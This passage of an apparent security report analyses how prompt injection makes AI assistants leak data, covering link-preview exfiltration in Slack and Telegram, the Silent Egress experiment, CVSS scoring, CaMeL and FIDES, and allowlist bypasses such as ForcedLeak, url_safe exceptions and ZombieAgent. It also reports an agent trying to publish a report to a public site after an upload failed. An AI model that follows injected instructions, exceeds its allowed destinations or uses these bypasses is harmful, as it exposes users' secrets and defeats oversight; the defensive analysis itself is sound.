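| A colleague's program loads an image with the code in its address | LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) |

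D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, reproduces the definitions. Its *Indirect* entry covers instructions that reach the model through a separate channel, such as a website or database, and notes that they may be hidden from the user. *Data from AI Services* notes that an agent may have access to data its users can't reach directly. *LLM Data Leakage* is more general and applies to any prompt that makes a model reveal sensitive information, including its training data. It is less useful here because it doesn't identify how the data left.

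Link previews don't fit neatly into the catalogue. MITRE D3FEND's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* gives emails, documents and customer records as examples of ways data can leave, while its *LLM Response Rendering* describes an image that the user's own program loads. Neither definition mentions a chat platform that automatically requests a link. The tool entry is the closer match because the assistant puts the data into the input of a posting tool. But an assessor who reported only that entry's number would leave out the preview, which is the part that needs fixing.

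ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as feasible if it has worked in research, demonstrated if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and realized if an attacker has used it in a real incident. By these definitions, Rehberger's attack through Slack previews counts as demonstrated, and the theft of emails through postmark-mcp counts as realized.

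The ATLAS entries change often enough that an assessor should record which release they used. Zenity helped write the tool entry, one of 14 agent techniques added in October 2025, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. By February 2026, ATLAS was at version 5.4.0. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE has since moved to monthly releases. They also describe scripts that MITRE planned to publish for testing prompt injection against company chatbots.

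OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software risks, uses broader categories. Its 2025 list for language model applications includes prompt injection (LLM01), sensitive information disclosure (LLM02), improper output handling (LLM05) and excessive agency (LLM06), which means giving a model more permissions or freedom than its task needs. Its 2026 list for agents includes agent goal hijack (ASI01) and tool misuse and exploitation (ASI02). Dana's leak fits all six, so these categories are better for explaining a finding to managers than for telling one route from another.

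### The Silent Egress experiment

Lan and colleagues automated a canary test. Their server received requests in 423 of 480 attack runs (88.1%) and in none of the 120 control runs.

The agent was a Python program that used qwen2.5:7b, a small open model. When a user's message contained a link, the program fetched the page and put up to 500 characters each of its title, description, body and link text into the model's context. The researchers disguised an instruction as a routine connection check and hid it in one of those four places. The instruction was to make a web request containing the user's API key.

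The researchers also varied whether the link led to the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction called for the key whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the resulting 16 combinations 30 times. The table combines the runs with and without redirects.

| Where the instruction was | Runs that contacted the server, key sent whole | Runs that contacted the server, key sent in pieces |
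|---|---|---|
| Title | 60 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
| Description | 58 of 60 | 39 of 60 |
| Body | 60 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Link text | 60 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Total | 238 of 240 | 185 of 240 |

Redirects made almost no difference. Splitting the key made the attack less reliable, probably because the model had to follow a longer instruction and keep count of the pieces. It also made the attack somewhat harder to detect, because a filter that looks for a complete key won't find one in any single request.

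These totals count contacts with the server, which are not always leaks. The researchers also report Leak@1, the share of runs in which the first request contained sensitive data, even a fragment. The first request contained sensitive data in 232 of 240 runs when the agent tried to send the key whole, but in only 63 of 240 when it tried to send pieces, although it contacted the server in 185 of those. Either the agent often sent something other than the key, or the check failed to recognise the fragments. Across both methods, the first request contained sensitive data in 295 of 480 runs, or 61%, so the share of runs with a leak is between 61% and 88%.

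The paper's Leak@1 and Leak@3 figures for the split key also can't both be right. It reports a Leak@1 of 26.3% and a Leak@3 of 15.8%. Leak@3 is the share of runs in which any of the first three requests contained sensitive data, so it can't be lower than Leak@1, the share in which the first request did. The Leak@1 figure agrees with the detailed results for each combination, so the mistake is probably in Leak@3, and the paper's claim that splitting the key reduces Leak@3 by 84% is unreliable. The researchers also defined a measure of how often all the pieces arrived, which would have shown how well splitting works, but they give no result for it.

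The success rate against other assistants, including commercial products, could be higher or lower than 88%. The researchers call their success rates a lower bound because their injected instructions were simple, but the set-up also favoured the attacker.

They suspect that stronger models could be more vulnerable, since such models are better at following instructions and using tools. The competition that He and Zharmagambetov describe gives some reason to doubt this, since attacks on even the most vulnerable leading model succeeded in only 8.5% of attempts. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but the 88% figure is a poor estimate for a leading model.

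The researchers' finding that 95% of successful attacks produced a benign reply is also hard to check, because they don't explain how they judged the replies.

### Comparing the defences

The researchers then tested defences against one version of the attack, which put the instruction in the page's body, used no redirects and sent the key whole. They tested each defence 30 times.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which a request arrived |
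|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| A warning never to obey web content | 20 | 20 |
| Markers around outside text, labelling it untrusted | 30 | 30 |
| Both the warning and the markers | 17 | 17 |
| A list of approved destinations | 30 | 0 |
| Rules against suspicious addresses | 25 | 0 |
| A filter for words such as "password" | 7 | 0 |
| A filter for random-looking text | 0 | 0 |
| All of the above | 0 | 0 |

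Five defences have a perfect score in the last column, but the evidence for them is very uneven. The approved list has the clearest result, but the attacker's domain was easy to block, and a real list may include a destination that an attacker can use. Willison noted that the default list for the browser in Antigravity, Google's programming agent, included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and see the requests sent to it.

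The rules against suspicious addresses, which the paper calls "redirect detection", had an easy test too. This part of the experiment had no redirects, but the rules also block any path containing the word "collect", and the attack addresses printed in the paper contain it. An address with an ordinary path, such as the /faults/ in Dana's example, would have passed.

The word filter acted in only 7 of the 30 runs, yet nothing reached the server in any of them. With no defence, the agent had tried to send the key every time. The researchers suggest that the model sometimes sent the key in a different form, but a key in a different form would have passed the filter and reached the server. They don't explain why the agent apparently stopped trying in the other 23 runs.

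The filter for random-looking text measures Shannon entropy, which is higher when a string contains many different characters in similar proportions. Each character that makes up a share p of the string contributes −p log₂ p bits, and the filter adds these contributions. It blocks only values that are longer than 10 characters and have an entropy above 4.0 bits.

The paper's own example of a key would pass this filter. SECRET_API_KEY_12345 has 20 characters. Fourteen of them occur once, while the letter E and the underscore occur three times each:

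14 × (1/20) × log₂ 20 + 2 × (3/20) × log₂ (20/3) ≈ 3.03 + 0.82 = 3.85 bits

The filter would also miss other secrets. A string's entropy can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of different characters in it, which is 4 for 16 characters. The filter would therefore miss every value of 16 characters or fewer, and hexadecimal keys of any length, because that common format uses only 16 symbols. Dana's code has only seven characters, too few for the filter to measure.

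Yet the agent never tried to send data in the 30 runs with this filter. The researchers suggest that the model avoids random-looking text when it knows about the monitoring. But the filter, as they describe it, checks a request after the model has written it, and they mention nothing that would tell the model the filter exists. A change in the set-up or a mistake in counting attempts could also explain the result. The last row of the table is hard to interpret for the same reason, because the combined defence includes this filter.

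In the comparison, warning the model helped somewhat, and code that checked the destination worked much better. The results for the two content filters are too hard to explain to count as evidence that they work, even though the table suggests they do.

### What a small number of trials can show

Even a sound test can leave a lot of doubt if it is short. Suppose an assistant leaks data in a share p of trials. The chance of seeing no leak in 30 trials is (1 − p)³⁰. If p is 9.5%, that chance is 5%. So after 30 trials without a leak, an assessor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 10%, but no more than that. The same calculation gives these limits for other numbers of trials:

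| Trials without a leak | Upper limit on the true leak rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 299 | 1% |

PromptArmor's attack on Copilot Cowork succeeded in all five trials, which supports a true success rate above about 55%, but doesn't establish that the rate is 100%. At a rate of 55%, five successes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time, because 0.55⁵ is roughly 0.05.

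Small samples also limit comparisons between defences. In the experiment by Lan and colleagues, 20 of 30 attacks got through with the warning alone, and 17 of 30 with the warning and markers. That difference could easily be due to chance. The drop from 30 with no defence to 20 with the warning alone is much more convincing. If the warning had no effect, all ten failed attacks would fall in the warning group only about once in 2,500 experiments.

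A retest needs more trials if the leak was rare before the repair. If an assistant leaked every time, a few runs without a leak are good evidence that something changed. If it leaked in 5% of runs, ten runs in a row would be clean 60% of the time even without a repair.

This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and that real attacks resemble them. Thirty runs of the same injected instruction show how the model responds to that instruction, but an attacker can keep rewording it. In the competition, 0.5% of attempts against the least vulnerable model succeeded. If every attempt had that chance, an attacker who made 200 would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Assessors should therefore vary the wording as well as repeat the test.

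Some parts of the system need fewer trials because they don't depend on the model. A list of approved destinations applies the same rule to every request, so 30 blocked requests to one domain reveal little more than one does. The assessor would learn more by trying different kinds of address, including ones that redirect.

### Scoring severity

Once an assessor has confirmed a leak, the company has to decide how urgently to fix it. Security teams commonly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a set of judgements about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. These judgements can differ widely for the same leak. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* scores CVE-2025-34072, the flaw in Anthropic's Slack connector, at 9.3 (critical), while Rehberger, who found it, scored it at 7.5 (high).

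VulnCheck used CVSS 4.0. With this version, the assessor first rates how hard the attack is (Rapid7, 2023). The assessor then rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity (whether an attacker can alter data) and availability (whether the system keeps working), separately for the vulnerable system and for other affected systems.

VulnCheck judged that the attack works over a network, is simple, and needs no special conditions, account or action by a user. It rated the loss of confidentiality as high. It also gave the highest rating to the harm to other systems' confidentiality, integrity and availability. This is harder to justify, because the description in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) mentions only the exposure of data. An attacker might use a stolen password to cause damage later, but that would be a further attack. Leaving out the integrity and availability ratings for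 other systems would barely change the score, to 9.2.

Assessors could also disagree about special conditions and user action. Tenable says an assessor should record special conditions if the attack works only when the target is set up in a particular way. According to Embrace The Red's advisory, the severity can be high if the assistant has access to private data and processes untrusted material, which sounds like such a condition. But the connector reads Slack channels, which may contain both private data and untrusted material, and it left previews on by default.

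The victim doesn't have to click the link, but in both of Rehberger's demonstrations someone first asked the assistant to work on a poisoned file. An assessor could reasonably score this as "passive" user interaction in CVSS 4.0, the setting for actions people take without meaning to help the attacker.

Rehberger did not publish the judgements behind his 7.5. The older version, CVSS 3.1, gives the same score to an easy attack that exposes data in one system and does no other harm. Different judgements about harm gave EchoLeak two scores, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US standards agency NIST. According to GCVE (2025), a public database of vulnerabilities, both assessors agreed on how easy the attack was. Microsoft decided that the harm extended beyond the vulnerable system and included a small loss of integrity, while NIST decided that neither was true. Counting harm to other systems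 raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and adding the small loss of integrity raises it to 9.3.

Rehberger also asked four chatbots to score the Slack flaw. ChatGPT and Grok made the same basic judgements, which give a score of 8.6 under the CVSS 3.1 formula, but they reported 9.1 and 9.3. Gemini gave 8.7 using the newer version of CVSS, and Claude did not answer. An assessor who uses a model for this should at least enter its judgements into an official calculator.

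Several databases list the 9.3 score for CVE-2025-34072, but they all repeat VulnCheck's assessment, so the repetition does not make the score more certain. NVD shows it with a note that NIST has not provided its own assessment. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the same number in *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), an entry it last changed in April 2026.

A company can adjust the published CVSS score for its own circumstances. A leak through Slack is more serious at a company whose assistant can reach passwords through another connector than at one that uses the assistant only for public documents. CVSS has no field for how often a model follows an injected instruction, so an attack that works once in 200 attempts can have the same score as one that works every time.

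## Turning previews off and restricting what can be sent

The developer of Dana's Slack connector can stop the preview leak by adding two settings, unfurl_links and unfurl_media, to every message the connector posts. The first controls previews of pages that are mostly text, and the second controls previews of images, video and audio.

Both settings have to be false, since that is the only case in which Slack says in its guide that it will stop crawling the link. If a developer turns off only one kind of preview, Slack presumably still requests the address to check what it leads to.

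Slack also doesn't show a preview when a link's visible label is part of its address, such as "example.com" for a link to that site. Developers shouldn't rely on this, because the guide doesn't say that Slack skips the request in this case, and the model usually writes the label.

### Preview settings on other platforms

Someone who runs an OpenClaw agent through Telegram can add `linkPreview: false` to the Telegram section of the agent's configuration file. PromptArmor found that data no longer reached its test site with this setting in place.

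The documentation for this setting has changed since then. OpenClaw's May 2026 documentation describes it only as turning off link previews. The late August version adds that the setting also disables automatic detection of items such as links in "rich text", a newer message format that is off by default. Anyone who switches to the new format should repeat the test.

OpenClaw can also attach a file to a Telegram message by giving the file's web address. An injected instruction could put private data in that address, which either OpenClaw or Telegram has to request to get the file. Turning previews off is unlikely to prevent this, since the file is not a preview.

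Developers who write their own Telegram software can turn off the link preview for individual messages. According to *LinkPreviewOptions*, a page in the documentation for the python-telegram-bot programming library, they can also choose which link Telegram previews. By default, it previews the first link in the message. Choosing a harmless link might stop Telegram from fetching the others, but disabling the preview is safer.

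Discord's developer documentation describes a flag, SUPPRESS_EMBEDS, that removes previews from a message. Administrators can also withhold the Embed Links permission from a role in a particular channel, so that links from accounts with that role appear there without previews. Both controls affect what people see, but it is unclear whether Discord's servers still request the page.

WhatsApp's interface for businesses has the safest default, because a message has no preview unless the program sending it sets `preview_url` to true. This default doesn't apply to an assistant that uses a personal account through other software.

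| Platform | Who can turn previews off | Default | What may still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack, for an app's messages | The app's developer, for each message | On, though Slack's guide is inconsistent about text links | Clicks, and posts from other apps |
| Slack, for one person's view | Each user | On | Possibly everything, if the setting only hides the card |
| Telegram, through OpenClaw | Whoever runs the agent | On | Clicks, attached files, and OpenClaw's other chat apps |
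| Discord | The app's developer, or an administrator for a role or channel | On | Clicks, and possibly the preview request itself |
| Teams | An administrator | On as of April 2024 | Clicks and displayed images; the effect on bots' posts is not established |
| WhatsApp, business interface | The app's developer, for each message | Off | Clicks, and messages sent through personal accounts |
| Google Chat | Not established | Not established | Test before use |

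Removing a preview after the message appears does not prevent a leak on any of these platforms. Slack lets people remove one by clicking an x beside it, but by then the request has already gone out.

### Off by default, approved domains or protected channels

On Embrace The Red, Rehberger recommends turning previews off by default in any connector that lets an AI system post to a messaging app. Readers lose only the preview card, and nobody has to judge which links are dangerous.

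He suggests a list of approved domains as a more selective option. Dana's company might want previews of its own fault reports, for example. Slack's two settings apply to the whole message, so the connector would have to inspect every link in a post and turn previews off if any of them led to a domain not on the list. The list also has to exclude domains where an attacker can collect requests, a problem that affects every check on addresses.

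A Slack app can register up to five domains and supply its own previews for links to them. Registration doesn't work as an approved list, because Slack requests the page itself if no app handles the domain. Registering the company's website therefore wouldn't stop Slack from requesting a page on an attacker's website.

PromptArmor would like messaging apps to let people configure previews for each chat or channel, so that a company could create channels that are safe for text written by a model. This would protect a channel even if the connector's developer forgot the preview settings or, as with Anthropic's archived Slack connector, stopped maintaining the code.

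Discord's Embed Links permission comes close to this proposal, if withholding it also stops the preview request. The company would still have to keep the assistant out of its other channels, because an attacker could tell the assistant to post there instead. In one of Rehberger's demonstrations, the injected instruction named the channel where Claude should post the link.

Turning link previews off by default is the better choice for most companies, because the developer can do this now and it works in every channel. A protected channel would be a useful second safeguard if platforms offered one.

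### Drafts and restricted recipients

Turning off previews doesn't stop the assistant from emailing the attacker. The company can prevent that by letting the assistant write messages but not send them. Dana's assistant could save its acknowledgement as a draft, and she would send it from her own mail program.

A draft is safe only if the program that stores it doesn't fetch its links or load its images. Displaying the draft as plain text prevents both. Drafts are also impractical for a customer service agent that answers thousands of emails.

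Another option is to let the assistant send messages but not choose who receives them. OpenClaw's ordinary replies work this way, because the software sends each reply to the chat where the original message arrived. But OpenClaw also has a send action that lets the assistant choose the recipient. A company that relies on this restriction has to disable the send action or limit where it can send. The documentation describes a switch that "disables all outbound messages including polls", but doesn't make clear whether it also blocks ordinary replies.

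An agent that replies only to the original sender can still leak data if the sender is an attacker. In Sharbat's test of a customer service agent, his team wrote to the agent's mailbox, so an automatic reply would have gone to them. Such an agent also needs a limit on what it can look up. If it could retrieve only the records linked to the sender's address, an injected instruction could not make it send other customers' details. The company would also have to verify that address, since attackers can forge one.

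An internal assistant can follow a simpler rule that blocks all messages to outside recipients. Group addresses and chat channels may include guests from other companies, so the software should check who will actually receive each message. Even then, the rule won't stop the assistant from writing private data in a public GitHub repository or sending Dana a message that contains an image hosted on the attacker's server.

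### Narrower permissions

A company can also limit what each connector can do. In *Data & security best practices for agentic Slack apps*, a guide from Slack's developer relations team, Kemple recommends sorting an app's permissions into three groups. The company restricts powerful administrative permissions to the most trusted apps and requires a review before an app can read channel history. It always allows the third group, which includes permission to post messages (chat:write).

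That is reasonable for an app that posts fixed notices, but less so for an assistant. In Rehberger's demonstration with Claude Code, permission to post was enough to leak an API key. An app that asks only for permission to post may look harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know what else the assistant behind it can read.

Kemple also describes automatic approval for apps that request only low-risk permissions. A company that uses this feature should treat permission to post as higher risk when a language model writes the messages. Whoever reviews the app should ask whether the connector turns previews off and which other connectors the assistant will use in the same session.

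For Copilot Cowork, PromptArmor advises companies that accept moderate risk to block plugins that can make changes in outside services. Administrators can also exclude a sensitive SharePoint site from Copilot's searches. This is meant to keep the contents of the site's files out of Copilot's answers, whereas blocking downloads still lets the assistant read the files. The drawback is that employees can't ask Copilot about them.

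The owner of an OpenClaw agent can deny it particular tools in one chat, and a denial at any level overrides permission at another. The agent could then keep all its tools in the owner's private chat and have far fewer in a group where strangers can post. This helps only when the dangerous text comes from the chat, not from a web page the owner asks the agent to read.

### What an approval screen has to show

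Many assistants ask the user to approve a message before sending it. Dana can catch a leak this way only if the screen shows everything that could cause one:

- Every recipient, including hidden copies. For a channel, repository or shared document, it should show who can read it.
- The full text, with any invisible characters made visible.
- The full address of every link and image, rather than just its label.
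- The contents of any attachment, and who can open any shared file.

The screen should show each image's address instead of loading the image, since loading it could cause the leak. For the same reason, an approval request shouldn't arrive as a chat message with previews turned on. OpenClaw can use Telegram to ask its owner to approve a command. If the command contains the attacker's address in a form that Telegram recognises as a link, Telegram might fetch it before the owner answers.

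Dana also has to approve the final version of the message. An approval screen in the assistant can't ensure this if a connector changes the message after approval, as postmark-mcp did.

Copilot Cowork skipped approval for messages it sent only to its own user. This is unsafe because such a message can still leak data through a link preview or an image. A company could safely skip approval for plain text with no links, images or attachments, as long as no connector can alter the message afterwards.

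Some products offer a "Don't ask again" button, which turns one approval into permission for every later message. PromptArmor recommends that companies forbid employees to use it for Cowork's emails, Teams posts, meetings and changes to files. It doesn't identify an administrator setting that would enforce this policy, so companies may have to rely on employees to follow it.

### How often people catch a dangerous request

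Even a complete approval screen is useless if nobody reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent test of this. Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's approval requests with a classifier meant to block risky actions.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

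Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that the check allowed. The rest of the results follow from those numbers:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
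| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the company had used both safeguards, so that either could stop a command, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Those six, which the testers caught, were about 5% of the 116 commands the check missed. People might look more carefully if they saw only the few requests that an automatic check found doubtful, but the study did not test this.

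The testers also became less careful as they worked. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic check did equally well throughout.

Anthropic sells the product and commissioned the study, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose by approving. The report also omits how often the check blocked harmless commands in the study. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% alone doesn't show how well the check distinguishes dangerous commands from safe ones.

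The study tested coding commands rather than messages, so its 13.6% figure is a poor estimate of how many leaking messages people would catch. They might catch more, because Dana knows her colleagues and might notice an unfamiliar recipient more easily than a programmer notices a bad command. They might also catch fewer, because the dangerous commands in the study were meant to be obvious, while a leaked code can sit in the middle of a long address. The decline over a session is more likely to apply to messages, because it comes from repetition.

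Anthropic's usage data also suggests that the number of requests matters. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, although most of those are probably safe. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. They may reject a plan just because they want the work done differently, so this doesn't prove that they are checking for danger, but it does show that they don't approve everything automatically.

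A company could therefore let Dana's assistant post plain text to her team without asking her, and require her approval only for messages that go to outsiders or contain links. She would see fewer requests, and the reason for each would be clear.

### What an automatic check can add

The 89% result is a good reason to use an automatic check before asking a person, but it is less reassuring if that check is the only protection against someone who can keep trying. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection of his notes, Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but points out that it would have missed 11% of the dangerous actions. He argues elsewhere in it that "99% is a failing grade" in security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

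Anthropic also paid for tests in which Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI safety, tried to defeat the check. Apollo inserted artificial attacks, including attempts to steal data, into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the check, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%, though some of those attacks had guided the improvements. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

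The test in which all 720 injection attempts failed provides less evidence about auto mode than it seems to. With the check and other safeguards off, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the same Claude models. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, that is about two successes in 2,160. The models resisted almost every attack by themselves, so the check had little left to stop. The attacks were also designed against an older model, whereas a real attacker could adapt them to the current one.

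Under its rules, the check should never approve sending secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. Before Claude submits code, it also looks at whether the destination is public, private or trusted, which is the kind of check that was needed in the GitHub leak.

Leaks can also happen without an attacker. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

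If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user could therefore be asked to approve an action caused by an injected instruction. The product should then explain why it blocked the earlier actions, since an ordinary approval request would give the user little reason to be suspicious.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. Those apps do more than coding, but the published results cover only Claude Code.

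### Rules based on where data came from

A company can restrict what the assistant sends with a rule based on what it has read, so that no person or classifier has to judge whether a message looks dangerous. For example, once a session contains text from an outsider, the software could stop the assistant from sending anything to outsiders.

In Dana's case, the rule would work like this:

1. Dana asks for the summary. The session contains only her request, so the assistant has no restrictions yet.
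2. The assistant opens the customer's document. The software marks the session as untrusted.
3. The assistant searches the engineers' channel and finds the access code. Searching is still allowed.
4. The assistant posts a plain-text summary to the team chat. The software allows it, because everyone in the chat works for the company.
5. The assistant tries to send an acknowledgement to the customer. The software blocks it or holds it for Dana to approve.

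The software can enforce the rule without recognising the hidden paragraph or the code, even if the model fully follows the injected instruction. But it has to account for every way a message can reach an outsider. If the post at step 4 had a link or an image, the software would have to treat it as an outside message, or turn off previews and remove images before posting it.

The rule is so strict that Dana's assistant couldn't acknowledge the document even before searching the private channel, when it had no code to leak. A more permissive rule would block outside messages only after the assistant had read both untrusted text and private data in the same session. The assistant could then acknowledge the document first and search the channel afterwards. This would be safe only if the session started without private data from earlier conversations or the assistant's memory.

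Neither version suits an agent whose job is to look up private records and answer customers. Every session would contain both kinds of text, so the software would block every reply. Such an agent needs a way to keep the two apart.

### CaMeL and FIDES

The tracking system that Lan and colleagues proposed would have trouble identifying which of two texts had influenced a model's output. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that avoids this problem by not giving one model both texts along with the power to act.

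CaMeL uses two models. One writes a short program from the user's request but never reads outside text. The other reads outside text but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from and who may read it, and checks each action against the rules before taking it.

For Dana's request, the program might have these steps:

1. Open the customer's document.
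2. Ask the second model to summarise the document.
3. Search the engineers' channel, and ask the second model in a separate request whether the code is still current. Accept only yes or no.
4. Post the summary and the answer to the team chat.

The hidden paragraph reaches the second model at step 2. It can spoil the summary, but it can't add a step that sends an email, because the program already exists. It also can't put the code into the summary, because the request to that model doesn't contain the code. The paragraph might still get the model to write a link to the attacker's server. If Slack fetched that link, the attacker would learn that somebody had posted the summary but wouldn't receive the code.

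The answer at step 3 comes from a private channel, so the software also has to check whether the support team may see it. The company could allow yes-or-no answers, or the software could ask Dana. She would find this easier than checking a long message for hidden data, since she would see only one word and its recipients.

The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving services such as email, banking and travel booking. It completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. That is a modest drop for protection that doesn't depend on recognising an attack. However, the guarantees cover only violations of rules someone has written, and a misleading summary may not violate any of them.

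Tasks that depend on instructions in a document are harder for this design. If Dana asked her assistant to "do whatever the customer needs", the first model would have to write the program without knowing what the customer had asked for. Letting the document determine the steps would bring back the risk that CaMeL removes.

FIDES, from researchers at Microsoft, allows more flexible planning. The system, described by Costa, Köpf and colleagues in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), labels data by how trusted it is and who may see it. The agent can store an untrusted document under a name and pass it between tools without reading it. If it needs information from the document, it can ask a separate model a narrow question. This lets the agent choose each step as it goes while keeping its own context trusted for longer. If the agent reads untrusted text directly, the software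 restricts what it can do next.

The researchers also tested FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark and report that it could complete a broad range of tasks while enforcing the rules. AgentDojo doesn't reproduce Slack's preview fetcher or a colleague's mail program, so a company would have to include those in its own rules.

Both designs depend on accurate labels. Dana's mailbox contains messages from colleagues and strangers, so a single label for the whole mailbox would be either too strict or unsafe. The software also has to control the last program that handles the message, because neither design can detect changes a connector makes after the final check.

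## Checking an address before it is fetched

A company that can't rebuild its assistant around a design like CaMeL or FIDES can still check each web address before any program requests it. The software only has to decide whether a request to that address could carry private data to an outsider, without tracking where every word of a message came from.

The simplest check is an allowlist of the domains the software may contact. It worked for Lan and colleagues because their attacker's domain was not on the list. A real attacker would look for a way to use an allowed domain.

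### How allowlists fail

A check can fail because it compares addresses incorrectly. Claude Code used to check whether an address started with the name of a trusted site such as modelcontextprotocol.io, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026). An attacker who owned example.com could have created the host name modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com, which would have passed the check. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.111.

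OpenAI points out that many legitimate sites have addresses that redirect visitors elsewhere. If the software checks only the first domain, it can approve a request that ends at the attacker's server, even if it compares that domain correctly. To prevent this, it has to check each new address before following a redirect. These checks don't help when a trusted server contacts the attacker itself, as a Microsoft server did in EchoLeak.

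An outsider may also be able to collect data at a trusted domain. By default, Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork could contact only a short list of domains, including the one for Anthropic's API. Willison (2026) describes how PromptArmor exploited this by injecting an instruction to upload the user's files to Anthropic. The instruction included the attacker's API key for the upload, so the files ended up in the attacker's account. To block this attack, the software would have to check whose key the agent was using as well as which server it was contacting.

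### ForcedLeak

A trusted domain can also change hands. In July 2025, the security company Noma reported an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce that used a domain Salesforce no longer owned. Noma called the attack ForcedLeak.

The attacker submitted an enquiry containing instructions for Agentforce through Web-to-Lead, a public form for potential customers. The attack took effect when an employee later asked Agentforce about the enquiry. As Willison explains, the instructions mixed trivial questions with a request for other leads' email addresses, then asked for an image with those email addresses in its URL. When the employee's browser loaded the image, it would send the email addresses to the attacker.

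Salesforce had a content security policy to stop the browser from loading images from unknown servers. But the policy still allowed my-salesforce-cms.com, whose registration had expired. The researchers bought the domain for $5, according to BeyondMachines, and received the leaked data there.

Salesforce recovered the domain and corrected its policy. On 8 September, it also began enforcing an allowlist, Trusted URLs, for Agentforce and its Einstein AI products, according to a timeline from Nudge Security. In a customer alert quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce promised that the list would keep malicious links from being "called or generated" through prompt injection. The allowlist goes further than the browser's policy because it also restricts which links an agent can show.

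TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that the repair required customers' administrators to list every outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption. Administrators are better placed than Salesforce to know which sites their company uses. But a domain on a customer's list can expire too, so somebody at each company should review the list and remove domains the company no longer needs.

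A short allowlist is practical for an agent that uses a few known sites. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) calls allowlists impractical for general research, which has to draw on many sources. OpenAI says strict lists also cause frequent warnings, which people learn to click through without thinking.

Looking for suspicious data in the address is a poor substitute. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* notes that ordinary applications also encode values in addresses, so a filter for encoded data would raise many false alarms. People are also unlikely to catch the leak. Users usually approve a whole tool, such as web search, without seeing each address it requests, and even detailed logs often truncate long addresses.

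### ChatGPT's early checks

OpenAI tried several ways to check addresses before it settled on its current rule. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* gives much of the history. Rehberger reported ChatGPT's zero-click leak to OpenAI in early 2023 but found little interest there in fixing it. Microsoft fixed the same problem in Bing Chat in May 2023 by generally preventing it from loading images.

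In December 2023, OpenAI added a check called url_safe. When an answer contained a link or an image, ChatGPT sent the address to OpenAI's servers, which checked whether it was safe. OpenAI didn't explain the rules, so researchers had to work them out by testing addresses.

Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot* found that the check accepted any domain by itself but usually rejected subdomains. This makes sense because an attacker who owns one domain can put any data in a subdomain at no extra cost, whereas sending data in the domain itself would require registering a different domain for each possible message. The check made exceptions for some well-known domains. It accepted any subdomain of google.com, and on openai.com it also accepted any path or query.

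Other researchers found exceptions they could exploit. Tenable got past url_safe after noticing that it always allowed addresses on bing.com. Rehberger used blob.core.windows.net, a Microsoft cloud storage domain where customers can set up their own storage areas. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* demonstrates a leak of a user's recent conversation history to that domain. Rehberger reported the flaw in October 2024, and OpenAI strengthened url_safe around August 2025.

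ChatGPT can also leak data by opening a page itself, even if its answer contains no link or image. In an attack called ShadowLeak, the security company Radware used this against Deep Research, ChatGPT's feature for long research tasks. Radware injected an instruction for Deep Research to add an employee's name and address to a link and open it. The restructuring email that OpenAI later reproduced fits this description, though OpenAI doesn't name the attack.

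OpenAI responded by making ChatGPT open addresses only exactly as it had received them and refuse to add anything to them, even if instructed to, according to a press report, *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*.

### ZombieAgent

This restriction assumed that an address written in advance couldn't reveal data the attacker didn't yet have. Radware's *ZombieAgent* shows that the choice of address can reveal it:

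1. The attacker emails the user a list of web addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space.
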